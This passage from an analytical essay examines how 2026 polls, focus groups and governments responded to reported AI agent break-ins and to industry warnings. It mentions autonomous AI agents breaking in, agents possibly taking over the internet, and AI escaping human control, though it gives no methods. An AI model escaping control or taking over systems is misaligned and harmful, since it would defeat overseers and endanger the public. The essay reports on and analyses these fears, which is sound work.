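The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender used the same incident to argue in *The Guardian* that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Governments can worry about both, though, and stricter checks on AI-generated intelligence would have helped in the spring whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

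### What did people say in September?

By the time most of the new polls appeared, people inside the industry had also issued warnings. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who had worked with him at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI exterminating humanity at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

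In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

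These figures can't show whether concern rose, because there are no earlier answers to the same questions. Quinnipiac did ask in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, about the same as in March. If the break-ins and warnings had made people more pessimistic about AI in general, the share expecting more harm should have risen. People may keep their everyday experience of AI separate from their fears about the future.

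The incidents don't seem to have made rogue AI the public's main fear either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the danger that the break-ins illustrated. Without an earlier poll that asked this question, we can't tell whether fewer people chose AI agents before July.

Comparisons over longer periods do show an increase, but only among some people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeated a question from 2023. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares 5,154 adults surveyed between 5 July and 1 August 2026 with a similar sample from late 2024.

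| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% | YouGov |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% | YouGov |
| Democrats confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% (2024) | 44% | Rutgers University |
| Republicans confident that AI will act in the public interest | 45% (2024) | 56% | Rutgers University |
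| Adults angry about AI | 19% (2024) | 30% | Rutgers University |

Concern rose by 19 points among liberals, who are a minority of Americans. If they make up 30% of adults and nobody else changed their mind, national concern would have risen by only about six points in three years.

Worry was also growing in Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the industry's warnings. On 16 September, members of the campaign group Pause AI protested outside Downing Street, the prime minister's residence. Polls can't capture this kind of action, though the protesters had presumably been worried long before July.

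### Incidents, warnings or party politics?

Three explanations for the rise in concern are hard to separate: the incidents themselves, the September warnings, and a political change that began earlier.

Politics probably explains much of the difference between liberals and conservatives. Both groups could read about the same break-ins, yet only one became more worried. The reversal in the Rutgers survey was also complete by 1 August, before Meta's disclosure and the September warnings. Between the two waves, a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. People may trust a technology more when their own side governs it. Before the July disclosures, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reported that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That question did not mention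 AI, so its figures are not directly comparable with the later ones.

The gap between the parties remained after the warnings. In a YouGov survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans described the risks of AI as very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Other attitudes had also begun to change before September. On 29 July, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that Gallup had found an increase in the share of people who think AI does more harm than good, and noted that other surveys had found a similar shift. The July incidents came too late to have started this trend, though they may have strengthened it.

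The best evidence about the incidents comes from a small study done between the July disclosures and the September warnings. The messaging firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment while they listened to a script about the risks of AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds.

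In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head AI companies, as a reason for people to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. It found that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and that people who might have dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now thought them plausible.

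This is close to what the availability heuristic predicts. An AI takeover is hard to imagine, and a real case makes it easier. The executives' warnings may have failed with conservatives because people who distrust AI companies can dismiss a warning from their leaders as advertising for a powerful product. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in those leaders. A break-in that embarrasses the company is harder to dismiss as advertising.

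But Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people stupider with one that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The groups were small, and the firm was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. The result also covers people's reactions during a session, and nobody checked whether they were still worried a month later.

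Most participants in the study had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in before the session, although OpenAI had disclosed it weeks earlier, so it can't have changed national opinion much by itself. The September warnings may have mattered because they brought the break-ins to more people's attention, while the break-ins made the warnings more believable. If so, the September increase depended on both.

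To separate the effects of the break-ins and the September warnings, a survey would need to ask the same question before July, in August and after the warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center came close to providing the first measurement when it asked a panel of American adults the same core questions about AI in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. Asking them again now would show how much opinion has changed since the break-ins, but not how much of that change came before the warnings.

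Engagious also found that participants in the first round supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government safety tests, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" for companies to turn off AI in a crisis. Similarly, 86% of Americans want independent safety standards, but many of them may be thinking about jobs, children or privacy. An incident could greatly change what people believe about extinction but hardly affect their support for such policies, because that support is already high.

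### Are people using AI less?

Incidents do not seem to have discouraged people from using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, compared with 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. The survey ended before the September warnings, but the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), released in October, found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the coming elections.

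Using AI doesn't appear to have reassured people much either. Half of all adults in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it daily. This is some evidence against the idea that a long run of safe experience makes people complacent. However, worried people may use AI less to begin with, which would make the comparison misleading.

People's fears may also be sincere even if they keep using chatbots, because one person who gives them up does almost nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe and loses a useful tool. The Rutgers respondents were much more cautious about how others should use AI. Fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for medical treatment.

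Most people want AI companies to be more cautious too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The CBS poll similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These answers are still only opinions. Repeating a question from early June, when 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, would better show whether the incidents had changed their priorities.

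### What have governments done?

The most forceful American action came before the July disclosures. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

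The break-ins that became public in July can't explain these steps unless officials already knew about them. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so the Commerce Department was probably more concerned about national security than about AI escaping human control. Governments can evidently restrict AI without a publicly known incident to prompt them, at least when they see a familiar kind of threat.

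Congress offers a better case for the influence of an incident. By 23 July members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill to require an emergency kill switch for AI systems, and Politico's report, which Biddle cites, linked the bill to alarm over OpenAI's break-in. The bill addresses loss of control directly. Its sponsors may already have been working on it, in which case the break-in affected its timing more than its content. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Biddle counts both proposals among the reactions to the incidents and warnings, though proposing a bill is much easier than passing one.

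President Trump at first dismissed the danger. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call to slow down, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The timing suggests he was responding to the warnings rather than the break-ins, which had been public for almost two months.

His tone then changed. By 30 September he had hosted the heads of AI companies to discuss safety standards, according to a report linked by Slashdot. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters, 2026).

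An incident may have contributed to this change, but other causes are at least as plausible. The polls in September showed widespread worry, and the midterm elections were on 3 November. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests as much concern with foreign threats and misuse as with loss of control. Trump's condition about China follows the logic of a race, in which a government holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups had the same objection to regulation, and most of them supported a binding international agreement as the solution.

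Trump did not go that far. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, 2026). That month his administration was also refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, 2026). The government's statements about AI risk are therefore a poor guide to its actions. It had also forced a company to withdraw its best models in June, three months before Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax.

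Australia is the clearest case of an incident influencing a government. Its government had suffered the Medicare breach itself, knew which company was responsible, and had reason to be angry that it found out three months late. Information Age links the government's plans for a crackdown on AI to the breach. But a leak of health data and a company's silence about it are familiar problems, and rules against them could do little to reduce the danger of a catastrophe. Mandatory incident reporting would help with both the familiar problems and the danger of a catastrophe, because governments would learn of break-ins early enough to look for a pattern.
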